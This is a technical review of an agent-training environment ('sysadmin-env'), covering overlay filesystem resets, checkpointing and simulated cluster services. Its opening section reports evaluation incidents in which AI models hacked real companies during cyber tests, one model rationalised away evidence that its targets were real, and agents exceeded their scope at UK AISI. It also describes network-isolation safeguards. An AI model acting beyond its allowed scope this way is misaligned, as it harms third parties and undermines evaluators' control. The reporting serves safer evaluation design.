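That first review missed some transcripts. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

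The other three companies gave similar explanations:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, reports that a model entered a real website whose name matched that of the fictional target.
- **Meta.** In a statement that appears in CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving its model internet access.
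- **Google.** According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said the model stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

None of these models had to break out of anything. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved no "sandbox escape", as The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. A stronger barrier around the kernel would have made no difference. Similarly, in Geiger's second test for Red Hat, a command sent the sandbox's secrets to another machine when a microVM was the only protection, but a filter that allowed connections only to the agent's model server blocked the same command.

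The misconfiguration seems to have come from a disagreement about the set-up. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some realistic tests need controlled access to the internet because real attackers can use it.

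The open connection was also hard to notice from the models' behaviour. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A few dozen trial runs would probably have looked normal, but directly trying to reach an outside address would have exposed the problem at once.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as mainly operational failures. By September it had concluded that its models had also acted recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

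Evaluators cannot count on a model to notice that its target is real and stop. One of Anthropic's models did so, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in the same run, it continued the attack in most cases.

A separate incident at UK AISI shows the risk of deliberately allowing internet access. The institute let agents go online to download tools. The prompt specified which simulated networks they could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. UK AISI detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

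### Closing the network and checking that it is closed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company's new rules for cybersecurity evaluations, which also apply to outside partners, close the network by default. The sandbox can connect only to the model's API, the interface programs use to send requests to the model, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators have to verify this set-up before every evaluation. They also monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond its scope.

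Two of the other rules would be useful in any administration test. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet may be false. Evaluators should confirm that each task has a solution, since agents that cannot reach their target often look for another way to reach it. The conflict over port 8080 in sysadmin-env can put an agent in a similar position.

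Sysadmin-env could have a stricter network rule than Anthropic's. The model runs outside the sandbox, as it does with Inspect, so the agent's commands do not need to reach even the API. But sysadmin-env currently often leaves the agent on the host's network. Anyone running the project with a capable model should block outgoing connections in the container or virtual machine around it, and the local connection to the portal would still work.

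For tasks that involve installing software, a local copy of the required packages is safer than general internet access, provided that the server holding it cannot forward requests to outside networks.

The check has to run inside the sandbox the agent will use, on the same host. A test on a developer's laptop proves little about a server where sysadmin-env falls back to proot.

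## How overlay filesystems reset a machine, and what the reset time leaves out

Before each new episode, a test environment has to undo everything the last agent did. If all the state that matters is in files, the environment can keep the agent's changes separate from the originals and then delete the changes. An overlay filesystem makes this easy by showing a read-only directory tree and a writable one as a single tree.

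Docker and Kubernetes already use overlays by default, according to gVisor's *Rootfs Overlay* (2023). Containers that run the same image share its files, and each container's changes disappear with the container. But changes to a bind mount, which gives a container direct access to a host directory, remain after the container exits, so resetting a sandbox does not clean a writable log directory that an evaluator has bind-mounted into it.

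In sysadmin-env, this matters mainly under the proot fallback, where an agent's changes to the host's program directories or to `/tmp` would remain after a reset.

### Lower, upper, work and merged directories

Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, the Linux kernel's documentation of the feature, gives a command of this form:

```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -olowerdir=/lower,upperdir=/upper,workdir=/work /merged
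```

- **Lower** holds the task's original files, including the planted fault. The overlay never writes to it.
- **Upper** starts empty and receives every change.
- **Work** is scratch space for the kernel. It must start empty and be on the same filesystem as the upper directory.
- **Merged** is where the combined tree appears. Sysadmin-env makes it the agent's root directory.

When the agent opens a path, the kernel looks in both the upper and the lower tree. A file in the upper tree hides any lower file at the same path. If both trees have a directory at that path, the agent sees the contents of both.

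Many overlays can share a lower directory, so a host can run 50 episodes from one copy of a task. Each episode needs its own upper and work directories. Brown warns that the result is undefined if two overlays share either.

### One edit, one deletion and a reset

The `nginx_crash` task illustrates all the steps with two small files. The web server's configuration file is missing a semicolon, and an old `nginx.pid` file holds the ID of a process that no longer exists. Both files are in the lower directory, and the nginx stub will not start until the agent has dealt with both.

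1. The agent reads `/etc/nginx/nginx.conf`. Only the lower tree has this file, so the kernel reads it from there.
2. The agent opens the file for writing to add the semicolon. The kernel first creates `etc/nginx` in the upper tree and copies the file there, with its owner, permissions and contents. This is called copy-up. The semicolon goes into the copy.
3. The agent deletes `/var/run/nginx.pid`. The kernel can't remove the file from the read-only lower tree, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper tree. The whiteout hides the lower file and is itself invisible to the agent.
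4. The agent starts nginx. The stub writes the word "running" to a new file, which exists only in the upper tree.

The two trees now contain:

```
lower/etc/nginx/nginx.conf    original, no semicolon
lower/var/run/nginx.pid       original, old process number
upper/etc/nginx/nginx.conf    repaired copy
upper/var/run/nginx.pid       whiteout
upper/run/nginx.running       new file
```

To reset the machine, the environment unmounts the overlay, empties the upper and work directories, and mounts the overlay again. It does this without a list of what the agent changed. Afterward, the semicolon is missing again, the old process number is back, and nginx no longer counts as running.

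Deleting a directory works similarly. If the agent then creates a new directory with the same name, the kernel marks it as opaque so that the old contents do not reappear.

Copy-up normally copies the whole file, however small the change. Adding one line to a 2 GB log copies all 2 GB into the upper directory. Changing the log's permissions does the same unless the overlay uses the `metacopy` option.

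An agent may also notice some differences from an ordinary filesystem. Brown lists several:

- Reading a file in the lower tree does not update its last access time, so an agent cannot use that time to find out which program reads a file.
- If one file has two names through a hard link, changing it under one name can leave the old contents under the other.
- A program that tries to rename a directory from the lower tree gets an error by default. The `mv` command handles this by copying the directory, but some programs may not.

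### Kernel overlay, fuse-overlayfs and plain copying

Sysadmin-env first tries the kernel's own overlay, then falls back to fuse-overlayfs, and finally to a plain copy of the task's files. fuse-overlayfs is an ordinary program that does the overlay's work outside the kernel. The kernel passes file operations to it through an interface called FUSE.

| | Kernel overlay | fuse-overlayfs | Plain copy |
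|---|---|---|---|
| What an ordinary user needs | A user namespace and a recent kernel | A user namespace, access to FUSE, and Linux 4.18 or later | Permission to read and write the files |
| What a reset does | Unmounts, empties the upper directory, mounts again | The same, and restarts the program | Deletes the tree and copies the original again |
| What makes a reset slower | More changes by the agent | More changes by the agent | A larger tree |
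| Speed of the agent's file operations | Close to normal | Slower, because another program handles them | Normal |

A plain copy is the simplest choice for a small task, and it has none of the differences that Brown lists. The time and disk space it takes become a problem when the tree contains a whole Linux system.

Since Linux 5.11, unprivileged users have been able to mount the kernel's overlay filesystem, but only inside a user namespace. The mounted tree is visible only in the associated mount namespace. A grader outside that namespace would see an empty merged directory, so it has to enter the namespace or work out the result from the upper and lower directories.

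The kernel also has to store markers, such as the one for opaque directories, as extended attributes, which are small labels attached to files. By default, only an administrator can write these labels, but the `userxattr` option switches to labels that ordinary users can write. The upper directory has to be on a filesystem that supports these labels, which rules out NFS network storage. This is a common obstacle on computing clusters, where home directories are often on NFS.

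File ownership can also be slow to set up. A user namespace maps user IDs, so the file owners recorded in an image may be wrong inside the namespace. One solution is to change the owner of every file beforehand. Arch Linux's *fuse-overlayfs(1)* describes another that needs less setup, in which fuse-overlayfs translates the IDs as it reads and writes.

Sysadmin-env puts the upper and work directories in `/dev/shm`, a directory held in memory. This makes changes fast and easy to discard, but any large file the agent writes uses up the host's memory. Docker also limits `/dev/shm` to 64 MB by default. An agent that exceeds the limit gets a "no space left" error that is not part of the task.

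### What the 2.40 milliseconds measure

The table in *teaching an llm to sre* lists a median reset time of 2.40 milliseconds for sysadmin-env over 100 runs, the slowest of which took 2.87 milliseconds. These resets used the code's plain-copy fallback instead of an overlay, because the container in which huggingmenfordays measured them lacked permission to mount one.

The script that produced the figure, *bench reset*, creates the files for `hpc_outage`, starts one sandbox, and repeatedly times the function that resets the sandbox's files. It runs no commands and changes no files between resets. This has little effect on the time for a plain copy, because the code copies the whole tree whatever the agent has done. The copy is fast because the task consists mainly of short text files and stubs, while the host supplies the ordinary programs.

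The team also states that resets with fuse-overlayfs take well under 1 millisecond, but publishes no measurements of them. Running the same script on a host that uses fuse-overlayfs would not verify the claim, because it would time the removal of an almost empty upper directory. A better test would carry out the reference repair before every reset. If each reset also has to stop and restart fuse-overlayfs, launching the program alone could take about a millisecond.

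### The rest of the reset

Resetting the files is one step of several. The Gymnasium wrapper does the following between two episodes of the same task:

1. It sends `exit` to the old shell and waits up to two seconds for the session to end.
2. It writes the task's original files again.
3. It resets the sandbox's files. This is the only step that the benchmark times.
4. It starts a new sandbox process with an interactive shell and waits for the prompt.
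5. It starts the simulated web portal and checks up to 20 times whether the portal answers, with a pause of a tenth of a second after each failed check. Every check launches a separate sandbox to run `curl`.
6. It runs the `ssh` stub to enter the login node, which starts another sandbox inside the first, and waits for the new prompt.

Step 1 probably takes the full two seconds in most cases, which is more than 800 times the published reset time. An episode normally ends with the agent on the login node, in the inner shell that step 6 started. The `exit` command closes only that shell and leaves the outer one open, so the wrapper waits until its time runs out and then closes the session by force.

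Many episodes do not use the benchmarked function. When the next task differs from the last, the wrapper destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. If the wrapper draws at random from all six cluster tasks, this happens five times out of six. According to huggingmenfordays, the HTTP server removes the sandbox after every episode, so it always creates a new one. Creating a sandbox includes two trial runs of bubblewrap to find out what the host allows.

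When the same task comes up twice in a row, step 2 carries a risk. By default, the wrapper deletes the old task directory and writes the files to a new one with a different name, but the existing sandbox still has the deleted directory as its lower layer. Brown warns that an overlay's behaviour is undefined if a lower directory changes while the overlay is mounted. A reset by copying may also have nothing to copy. This problem can't appear in the benchmark because it keeps the same lower directory throughout. The task's files are identical each time, so the wrapper could leave them in place.

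huggingmenfordays conclude that resets are no longer the bottleneck in training. They may be right, but the evidence would have to be the time from the call to `reset` until the agent receives its first observation, compared with the length of an episode.

### Reset, checkpoint and fork

A reset returns the environment to the start of the task. A checkpoint saves the environment's state at any moment, including halfway through an episode, so that the environment can return to that state later. A fork starts several independent copies from one saved state.

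Training with GRPO needs forks from the start of the task, one for each attempt in a group. Some newer methods also branch from the middle of an attempt, as does tree search, which tries one series of commands, goes back to an earlier point, and tries another.

Overlays make it easy to reset, checkpoint and fork a machine's files. A checkpoint keeps the current upper directory as a read-only layer and adds an empty one above it. A fork gives each copy its own empty upper directory over the same lower layers. Neither operation saves the memory of running programs.

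Suppose a test environment runs a real nginx server with the wrong port number in its configuration. The agent corrects the file and reloads nginx. The environment then restores the files but leaves nginx running. The wrong port number is back on the disk, while nginx still uses the correct one from memory. The next agent finds a working website, and a grader that only requests the front page passes that agent before it has repaired anything. The fault reappears when somebody restarts nginx.

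Restoring only the processes causes the opposite problem. As Dong, Du and colleagues explain in *DeltaBox* (2026), a restored program then works with files that have changed since its memory was saved.

The simplest way to reset is to stop every process and restart the necessary ones. Sysadmin-env does this, and it works because the stubs keep the cluster's state in files. Restoring a checkpoint from mid-episode is harder, because the environment has to bring back programs partway through their work.

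One way to restore a sandbox to an earlier point is to start again and repeat every command up to that point. Dong and colleagues found that this took 14.2 seconds on average in code-repair tasks. Repeating the commands took 51% of that time, and restarting the program inside the sandbox and loading its data took 45%. Copying the files took the other 4%, so even an instant file reset would have saved only about half a second.

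### DeltaBox: saving files and processes together

Dong and colleagues compare existing methods by what they save and how long they take. The ranges are general estimates, while the single figures are averages from their own tests. CubeSandbox and E2B are sandbox systems based on virtual machines.

| Method | Saves files | Saves processes | Checkpoint | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes | No | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s |
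| Directory copy | Yes | No | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s |
| Docker commit and restart | Yes | No | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Btrfs or LVM disk snapshot | Yes | No | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| Firecracker microVM snapshot | No | Yes | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Yes | Yes | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | Yes | Yes | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Sysadmin-env's copy time is far below the range for directory copies because its directory tree is small. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is faster for a task of a given size.

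DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. In the team's tests, a typical step changed about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. The system makes a checkpoint while the model is choosing its next command:

1. The worker, a program in the sandbox that carries out the agent's commands, duplicates itself with the `fork` system call. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template. The two processes share their memory until one of them changes part of it, so there is little to copy.
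2. DeltaBox makes the current upper layer read-only and places an empty layer on top.
3. A tool called CRIU, which can save running processes to disk, writes a second copy in the background in case DeltaBox has to remove the template from memory.

To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current worker, switches back to the earlier file layers, and makes a new worker from the template. It sends no commands to the new worker until both the files and the process are ready.

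An ordinary overlay does not allow step 2, because its layers are fixed once it is mounted, and it can't be unmounted properly while a program has files open. Dong and colleagues therefore extended the kernel's overlay code. Their version switches layers in 0.19 milliseconds, about a tenth of the total restore time. If the template is gone, restoring from CRIU's copy takes 9.29 milliseconds.

The system was tested on tree searches for code repair, each with about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. In replays of 12 of these searches, saving and restoring state with the system added 1–2% to the time spent on the model and its commands. Saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox.

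DeltaBox's results may not carry over to systems administration. It restores the worker process and the files in the task's code repository, but not other files or the state of the sandbox's kernel. If an agent edited `/etc`, changed a route or mounted a disk, those changes would remain after a reset unless somebody extended the system to cover them. The fast template also works only when the worker has no other threads or child processes running. A sandbox with live services would have to use CRIU's copy every time, and saving a database server could take longer than saving the small worker in the tests.

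A reset also does not undo changes outside the sandbox. If the agent has written to a database on another machine, those writes remain after the first machine is restored. A task with several machines needs a checkpoint of all of them taken at the same moment.

Saving a whole virtual machine is slower but covers its kernel, its services and, with a matching disk snapshot, all of its files. That coverage is probably worth several hundred milliseconds for an administration task with real services.

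### How much of an episode is set-up

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, measured where the time goes when agents repair code in containers. They ran 144 tasks with two models on one 24-core machine. The median task took 8.1 minutes. The time divided as follows:

| Stage | Share of total time |
|---|---|
| Starting the container and the agent's software | 31–48% |
| Running the agent's commands | 13–24% |
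| Waiting for the model | 40–45% |

The set-up share is surprisingly high, especially as it excludes downloading the images. Although the containers used overlays, they were slow to start, mostly because Podman, the container program, had to change file ownership in the image's overlay layers to match the user namespace. The images were between 2.9 and 17.3 GB, and larger ones took longer. The result depends heavily on this configuration, and a tool that translates ownership as files are accessed, as fuse-overlayfs can, might avoid much of the delay.

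The benefit of a faster stage depends on its share of the total. If a stage takes a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole episode becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

In an eight-minute episode, cutting the file reset from 52.4 to 2.4 milliseconds saves 50 milliseconds, or about 0.01% of the episode. Removing all set-up would cut the episode to about five and a half minutes if set-up takes 31% of the time, the low end of Zheng and colleagues' range, or to about four minutes and ten seconds if it takes 48%, the high end.

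The speed of ordinary file operations can easily matter more than the speed of the reset. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* that running commands took 13–48% of the total time, depending on the agent software and the tasks. If a slower filesystem made every command take 10% longer, an eight-minute episode would take 6 to 23 seconds longer. An evaluator who chooses fuse-overlayfs for its quick resets could lose far more time during the episode than the reset saves.

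### Faster preparation in SWE-MiniSandbox

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of faster preparation on training with SWE-MiniSandbox, which prepares each attempt by unpacking compressed archives. For a model with 3 billion parameters, average preparation time fell from 89 seconds with containers to 24 seconds with SWE-MiniSandbox, and the average attempt fell from 367 to 273 seconds.

Faster preparation accounts for 65 of the 95 seconds saved. The agent also spent less time on the task itself, but this did not hold for every model. With another of the three models, the agent took about 15 seconds longer on the task in SWE-MiniSandbox, so the total time fell by only 51 seconds.

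Models trained in SWE-MiniSandbox performed about as well as models trained in containers. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 5.2% to 8.6% of test problems solved when trained in containers, and from 5.8% to 9.2% when trained in SWE-MiniSandbox. The two other models also finished within a percentage point of their container-trained versions. Each result comes from a single training run, so the choice of environment could still have a small effect.

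The advantage depended on how many environments started at the same time on one machine:

| Environments at once | Preparation, containers | Preparation, SWE-MiniSandbox | Whole attempt, containers | Whole attempt, SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67 s | 11 s | 350 s | 228 s |
| 128 | 87 s | 20 s | 361 s | 236 s |
| 256 | 124 s | 116 s | 431 s | 551 s |

At 256 environments, the processors and disks were overloaded, and the lighter sandbox became the slower of the two overall. Splitting the environments between two machines brought the lighter sandbox's preparation time back to 21 seconds. Yuan and colleagues suggest using an overlay to reduce the load on the disk. Copying and unpacking files took nearly half of their preparation time, so an overlay might roughly halve it. Creating the isolated terminal sessions took another 35%, which an overlay would not change.

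A benchmark that resets one sandbox at a time, as sysadmin-env's does, cannot reveal this kind of slowdown.

### Where faster start-up pays off

Short tasks gain the most from faster startup. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) speeds up data-analysis sandboxes by restoring a process that has already loaded common Python packages. Loading packages can take longer than starting the sandbox, and resetting the files doesn't shorten it. Restoring a snapshot takes a fixed 0.32 seconds plus about 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of memory, so a 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds. Readie therefore keeps a few dozen small snapshots and picks the best match for each piece of code.

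On 1,084 tasks from three agent benchmarks, Readie made start-up 9.1 times faster but reduced the total time by a factor of only 1.3. The total time fell by a factor of 13 on InfiAgent, a benchmark of short questions about data files, but by a factor of only 1.2 on the other two, whose code runs longer.

Even these figures are too optimistic for a complete agent, because Sivaraman and colleagues replayed code that a model had written earlier, and their totals leave out the time spent waiting for the model. The average saving was about 3.6 seconds per task, or less than 1% of an eight-minute episode.

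The same idea could help with administration tasks that use real services. Evaluators could take the snapshot after a database or cluster manager has started, so that no episode has to wait for startup. They would have to introduce the fault either before taking the snapshot or after restoring it.

Start-up also matters when expensive hardware has to wait for it. In synchronous training, the graphics processors (GPUs) are idle until the sandboxes are ready. Dong and colleagues calculate the share of time in which the GPUs are busy as

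$$U = \frac{T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{sandbox}} + T_{\text{gen}} + T_{\text{train}}}$$

where the three times are for creating the sandboxes, generating the model's attempts and updating the model. With 16 or 64 attempts at once, they get 95–97% for DeltaBox, 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox.

The differences are large partly because the training steps were very short. The reported figures for 64 attempts imply that a whole step took about 8 seconds with DeltaBox, 12 with E2B and 17 with CubeSandbox, so the slower systems added 3 to 9 seconds per step. If each attempt lasted eight minutes, the same delay would add less than 2% to the step time.

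A training program can also hide much of the delay by preparing the next sandboxes while the current episodes are still running. This requires extra memory but no change to the filesystem or the kernel. Tree search benefits less because the earlier state it will return to isn't determined until the search selects it.

### Crowded hosts

Sandboxes spend much of their time waiting for a model, so putting more of them on a machine than it could run at full speed can save considerable money. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TideSand* that processors and memory for the sandboxes made up between 16% and 74% of the total cost of running three OpenAI models on a set of terminal tasks, with the highest share for GPT-6 Luna.

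The danger is that several agents will start resource-intensive commands at the same moment. Li and colleagues tested this with AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs run faster. They scored the same finished programs on a crowded machine and on one that reserved full resources for every sandbox. Scores on the crowded machine differed from those with reserved resources by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. A second run with reserved resources differed from the first by 1%.

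TideSand delays a demanding command until the machine has enough free resources to run it. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow response from the model, and the command then runs at its normal speed. Scores differed by 4% on average from those with resources reserved for every agent, and the machine completed 3.8 to 10 times as many commands per hour. Before some demanding commands, TideSand also saves the sandbox's files and processes so it can undo the command and run it later if the machine becomes overloaded. It made these checkpoints for fewer than 3% of commands.

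AlgoTune is an extreme case because its scores are based on running time. A grader that reads a route file returns the same result on a slow machine. Crowding can still affect an administration task by causing it to exceed a time limit or by making a healthy service look slow.

In sysadmin-env, a slow portal start after a reset can change the task before the agent's first command. The wrapper checks up to 20 times whether the portal responds, then starts the episode even if it hasn't. If the machine is too busy for the portal to be ready by then, the agent's first request fails to connect instead of returning the 502 error the task is meant to show. The agent may then look for a fault in the portal that isn't part of the task.

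## Simulating services and several machines with stub programs

The stubs in Sysadmin-env keep the cluster's state in files, so the environment can reset the cluster by deleting file changes. This design also limits what an agent can observe and repair.

### What a stub is

A stub has the name and output format of a real tool, but it reads and changes a simple model of the service instead of running the service itself. The model can be very small. In `nginx_crash`, the `nginx` stub's model is just two checks on files and a third file that records whether the server is running.

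Software testers often call such a program a fake, and use "stub" for something that returns a fixed answer. A fixed answer is not enough here, because an agent's actions have to change what it sees next.

An environment can produce the output of a command in at least four ways. This is how each would handle `systemctl restart slurmd`:

| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real service with a planted fault | The real `slurmd` starts, reads its configuration and contacts the cluster's controller | Uses more memory, starts slowly, and its timing varies |
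| Stub | A short program checks a few conditions and changes a file | Covers only the conditions that its author wrote |
| Recorded answer | The environment returns output saved during an earlier incident | Has no output for actions that nobody took at the time |
| Language model | A second model writes plausible output | Later output may contradict earlier output |

A language model can respond to any command, while a stub can't handle one that nobody planned for. But if the model's output shows that `slurmd` is running, there is no guarantee that it will show the same thing five commands later. Stubs stay consistent with one another because they all use the same file.

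A program that replaces a command can also filter requests to the real service. For example, a sandbox on a real cluster may replace `sbatch`, Slurm's command for submitting jobs, with a program that checks each job and passes it on to Slurm. Slurm still runs the jobs, so the cluster's actual state remains outside the sandbox.

### The state file and its locks

The stubs for the cluster tasks store the cluster's simulated state in the JSON file `/mnt/shared/slurm_state.json`. The `sinfo` and `squeue` stubs print parts of this file as tables, and the `systemctl` stub changes it.

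Each stub locks the file first. `sinfo` and `squeue` take a shared lock, which any number of programs can hold at once. `systemctl` takes an exclusive lock, which only one program can hold, and only while no program holds a shared lock. `sinfo` therefore never reads a half-written file.

The exclusive lock also prevents lost updates. Suppose the agent restarts munge in the background and restarts `slurmd` immediately afterwards. Without locks, this could happen:

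1. Both copies of the `systemctl` stub read the file, which lists both services as failed.
2. The first copy changes munge to running and writes the file.
3. The second copy changes `slurmd` to running and writes its own version, in which munge is still failed.

The agent would have restarted munge successfully and then found it broken. If each copy holds the exclusive lock from before it reads until after it writes, the second copy has to wait and then reads the correct file.

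According to *teaching an llm to sre*, the locks keep parallel attempts from corrupting one another. Every episode has its own copy of the file, so the locks should rarely be needed for that. They are mainly useful when two commands overlap within one episode.

These locks work only between programs that use them. A text editor or a `printf` command can overwrite the file at any time, which creates a problem for grading.

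### The cluster repair, command by command

The eight commands that repair `hpc_outage` use a mixture of stubs and real programs:

| Command | What runs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `sinfo` | Stub | Reads the state file and shows `compute-01` as drained |
| `squeue` | Stub | Reads the state file and shows the job `cfd_simulation` waiting |
| `ssh compute-01` | Stub | Opens a shell in the compute node's directory tree |
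| `cat` | Real program | Prints the broken route file |
| `printf` | Real shell | Overwrites the route file |
| `systemctl restart slurmd` | Stub | Checks the route file and changes the state file |
| `exit` | Real shell | Returns to the login node |
| `curl` | Stub | Sends a request to the simulated portal, which is a real web server |

The first command gives a misleading clue. The deployment guide *deploying EnterpriseHPC-v0 to hugging face spaces*, by huggingmenfordays, shows the expected result as `compute-01` drained with an "IB fabric fault". IB stands for InfiniBand, a fast network that many clusters use alongside ordinary Ethernet, but the planted fault is in the settings for `eth0`, an Ethernet card. This is reasonable to test because the reason given for a real drained node can also be wrong or out of date.

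The correct route file has four lines, which huggingmenfordays give in their presentation script:

```
ADDRESS0=10.10.0.0
NETMASK0=255.255.0.0
GATEWAY0=10.10.1.1
DEVICE0=eth0
```

In outline, the `systemctl` stub then does the following:

```
take the exclusive lock
read the state file
if the route file on compute-01 equals the expected text:
    mark slurmd as running and compute-01 as idle
otherwise:
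    leave slurmd failed and compute-01 drained
write the state file and release the lock
```

The portal has a rule of its own. For each request, it compares the route file with the expected text and returns 200 if they match or 502 if they don't. It doesn't look at the state file. Together, the two rules give the cluster three conditions:

| Route file | `slurmd` | `compute-01` | Portal | How the agent gets there |
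|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Failed | Drained | 502 | The episode starts here |
| Correct | Failed | Drained | 200 | The agent corrects the file |
| Correct | Running | Idle | 200 | The agent then restarts `slurmd` |

Restarting `slurmd` too early leaves the cluster in the first condition, so an agent can't succeed by restarting things until something works.

The second condition could mislead an agent, probably unintentionally. The portal works again even though the node still takes no jobs, so an agent that confirms its repair with `curl` could stop one command too soon. On a real cluster, the portal's front page usually runs on a separate web server and wouldn't depend on one compute node's route file.

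The final check with `curl` has little effect on training because the episode is complete as soon as the route is correct and the node is idle, which happens at the sixth command. A model trained on these episodes gets no practice in checking its work after the repair.

### How a drained node recovers in real Slurm

The stub stores a node's condition as one word, such as "drain" or "idle". Real Slurm stores a basic state and any flags that apply on top of it. The documentation from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists seven basic states and 15 flags, one of which is drain. A node can therefore be healthy, connected and idle but still closed to new jobs.

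Restarting `slurmd` leaves this flag in place. As in Kambli's case at Crusoe, an administrator has to reopen the node with a separate command:

1. The administrator runs `scontrol update NodeName=compute-01 State=RESUME`.
2. Slurm's controller removes the drain flag, sets the node to idle and marks it as not responding.
3. The controller asks `slurmd` on the node to register.
4. When the node registers, the controller removes the "not responding" mark and can send it jobs.

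Powell (2016), in *nodes staying offline despite "ReturnToService=2"*, told SchedMD that Slurm had drained a node with three GPUs because it counted too few of them. He expected the `ReturnToService` setting to reopen the node automatically, but it stayed drained no matter how long he waited. The node was idle half a minute after he ran the `RESUME` command.

The guide for Omnia, a toolkit for setting up clusters, also treats the two as separate. It tells the administrator to look up the reason, make sure `slurmd` is running, test the network, resume the node, and confirm with `sinfo` that it is idle.

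huggingmenfordays could bring their simulation closer to this with a small change. The state file would need separate entries for the drain flag and for `slurmd`. `systemctl` would change only the second, and `scontrol update` only the first. The correct repair would then take one more command, and the agent would have to know why.

### Several machines in one sandbox

The cluster's two machines are two directories. Each contains its own `/etc` and the other files that make it look like a separate computer:

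```
/nodes/login/          the login node's files
/nodes/compute-01/     the compute node's files
/mnt/shared/           the same directory on both nodes
```

When the agent types `ssh compute-01`, the `ssh` stub does four things:

1. It checks that `/nodes/compute-01` exists.
2. It starts a second bubblewrap sandbox inside the first, with that directory as the root. This is why the cluster tasks need the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability.
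3. It attaches `/mnt/shared`, so the stubs on both nodes use the same state file.
4. It sets the machine's name and the shell prompt, then starts a shell.

From then on, `/etc/sysconfig/network-scripts/route-eth0` refers to the compute node's file. This convincingly simulates a switch to another machine without a second operating system or a network between the two.

This works fully only in the Gymnasium wrapper, which has a persistent shell. Under the HTTP server, the shell on `compute-01` probably ends when the command that opened it ends, so the agent's next `cat` would look for the route file on the wrong machine.

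The proot fallback causes another problem because the `ssh` stub still needs bubblewrap. Unless the stub has its own fallback, the agent cannot log in to the compute node. It might still be able to edit the node's files through `/nodes/compute-01`, a shortcut that no real cluster offers.

The simulated machines also cannot reproduce some failures that occur in real clusters. They share one kernel, so neither can crash or restart without the other, and a program that uses up the memory on one affects both. They also share one clock, so their times cannot differ. In a real cluster, munge rejects messages if the clocks of two nodes are too far apart, which can make a healthy node unreachable to Slurm.

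The simulated machines also have no network link between them. The `ssh` stub only opens a directory, so it works even though `compute-01` has a broken route. If the login node needed that route to reach a real `compute-01`, the connection would fail, and the administrator would have to use a separate management network or the machine's console.

Partial failure is probably the most important thing missing from the simulation. In a real cluster, the controller relies on the last message it received from each node. A node may have failed a few seconds ago while the controller still lists it as idle, or it may be working normally while its replies get lost. Slurm's "not responding" flag exists because of this uncertainty. The simulated nodes all read the same file, which is always right, so an agent never has to decide which of two conflicting reports is correct.

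### The other five cluster faults

| Task | Planted fault | Intended repair |
|---|---|---|
| `hpc_munge` | Wrong permissions on the munge key, plus the broken route from `hpc_outage` | Correct both, then restart munge and `slurmd` in that order |
| `hpc_pid_stale` | A file with an old process number, left over from before a reboot, stops `slurmd` from starting | Delete the file and restart `slurmd` |
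| `hpc_gpu_ecc` | The first GPU reports memory errors that it cannot correct | Reset the GPU with `nvidia-smi -r -i 0` |
| `hpc_nfs_stale` | The connection to the shared network directory is no longer valid | Detach the directory, attach it again and restart `slurmd` |
| `hpc_ood_apache` | A one-character typo in the configuration of the portal's web server | Correct the typo and reload the server |

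Three of these faults would also be problems with files on a real system, so the simulation loses little realism. The agent reads and edits the munge key, the PID file or the web server's configuration with ordinary tools.

On a real machine, the GPU's memory errors are in the hardware and the network directory's broken connection is in the kernel, but the stubs represent both as values in files. This lets evaluators run `hpc_gpu_ecc` without a GPU. On live machines, they would have trouble producing the same memory error on demand.

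`hpc_nfs_stale` shows how such a simulation can be inconsistent. The directory with the broken connection, `/mnt/shared`, also contains the state file that `sinfo` and the other stubs need to work. On a real node, every attempt to read a file there would fail with a "stale file handle" error, but in the simulation the state file has to stay readable. An agent that tests the directory by reading this file will find nothing wrong.

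### Commands that have no stub

A stub's author has to guess which tools the agent will use. The stubs for `hpc_outage` cover `sinfo`, `squeue`, `systemctl`, `scontrol`, `ssh` and `curl`. The `scontrol` stub handles only requests to show or update a node.

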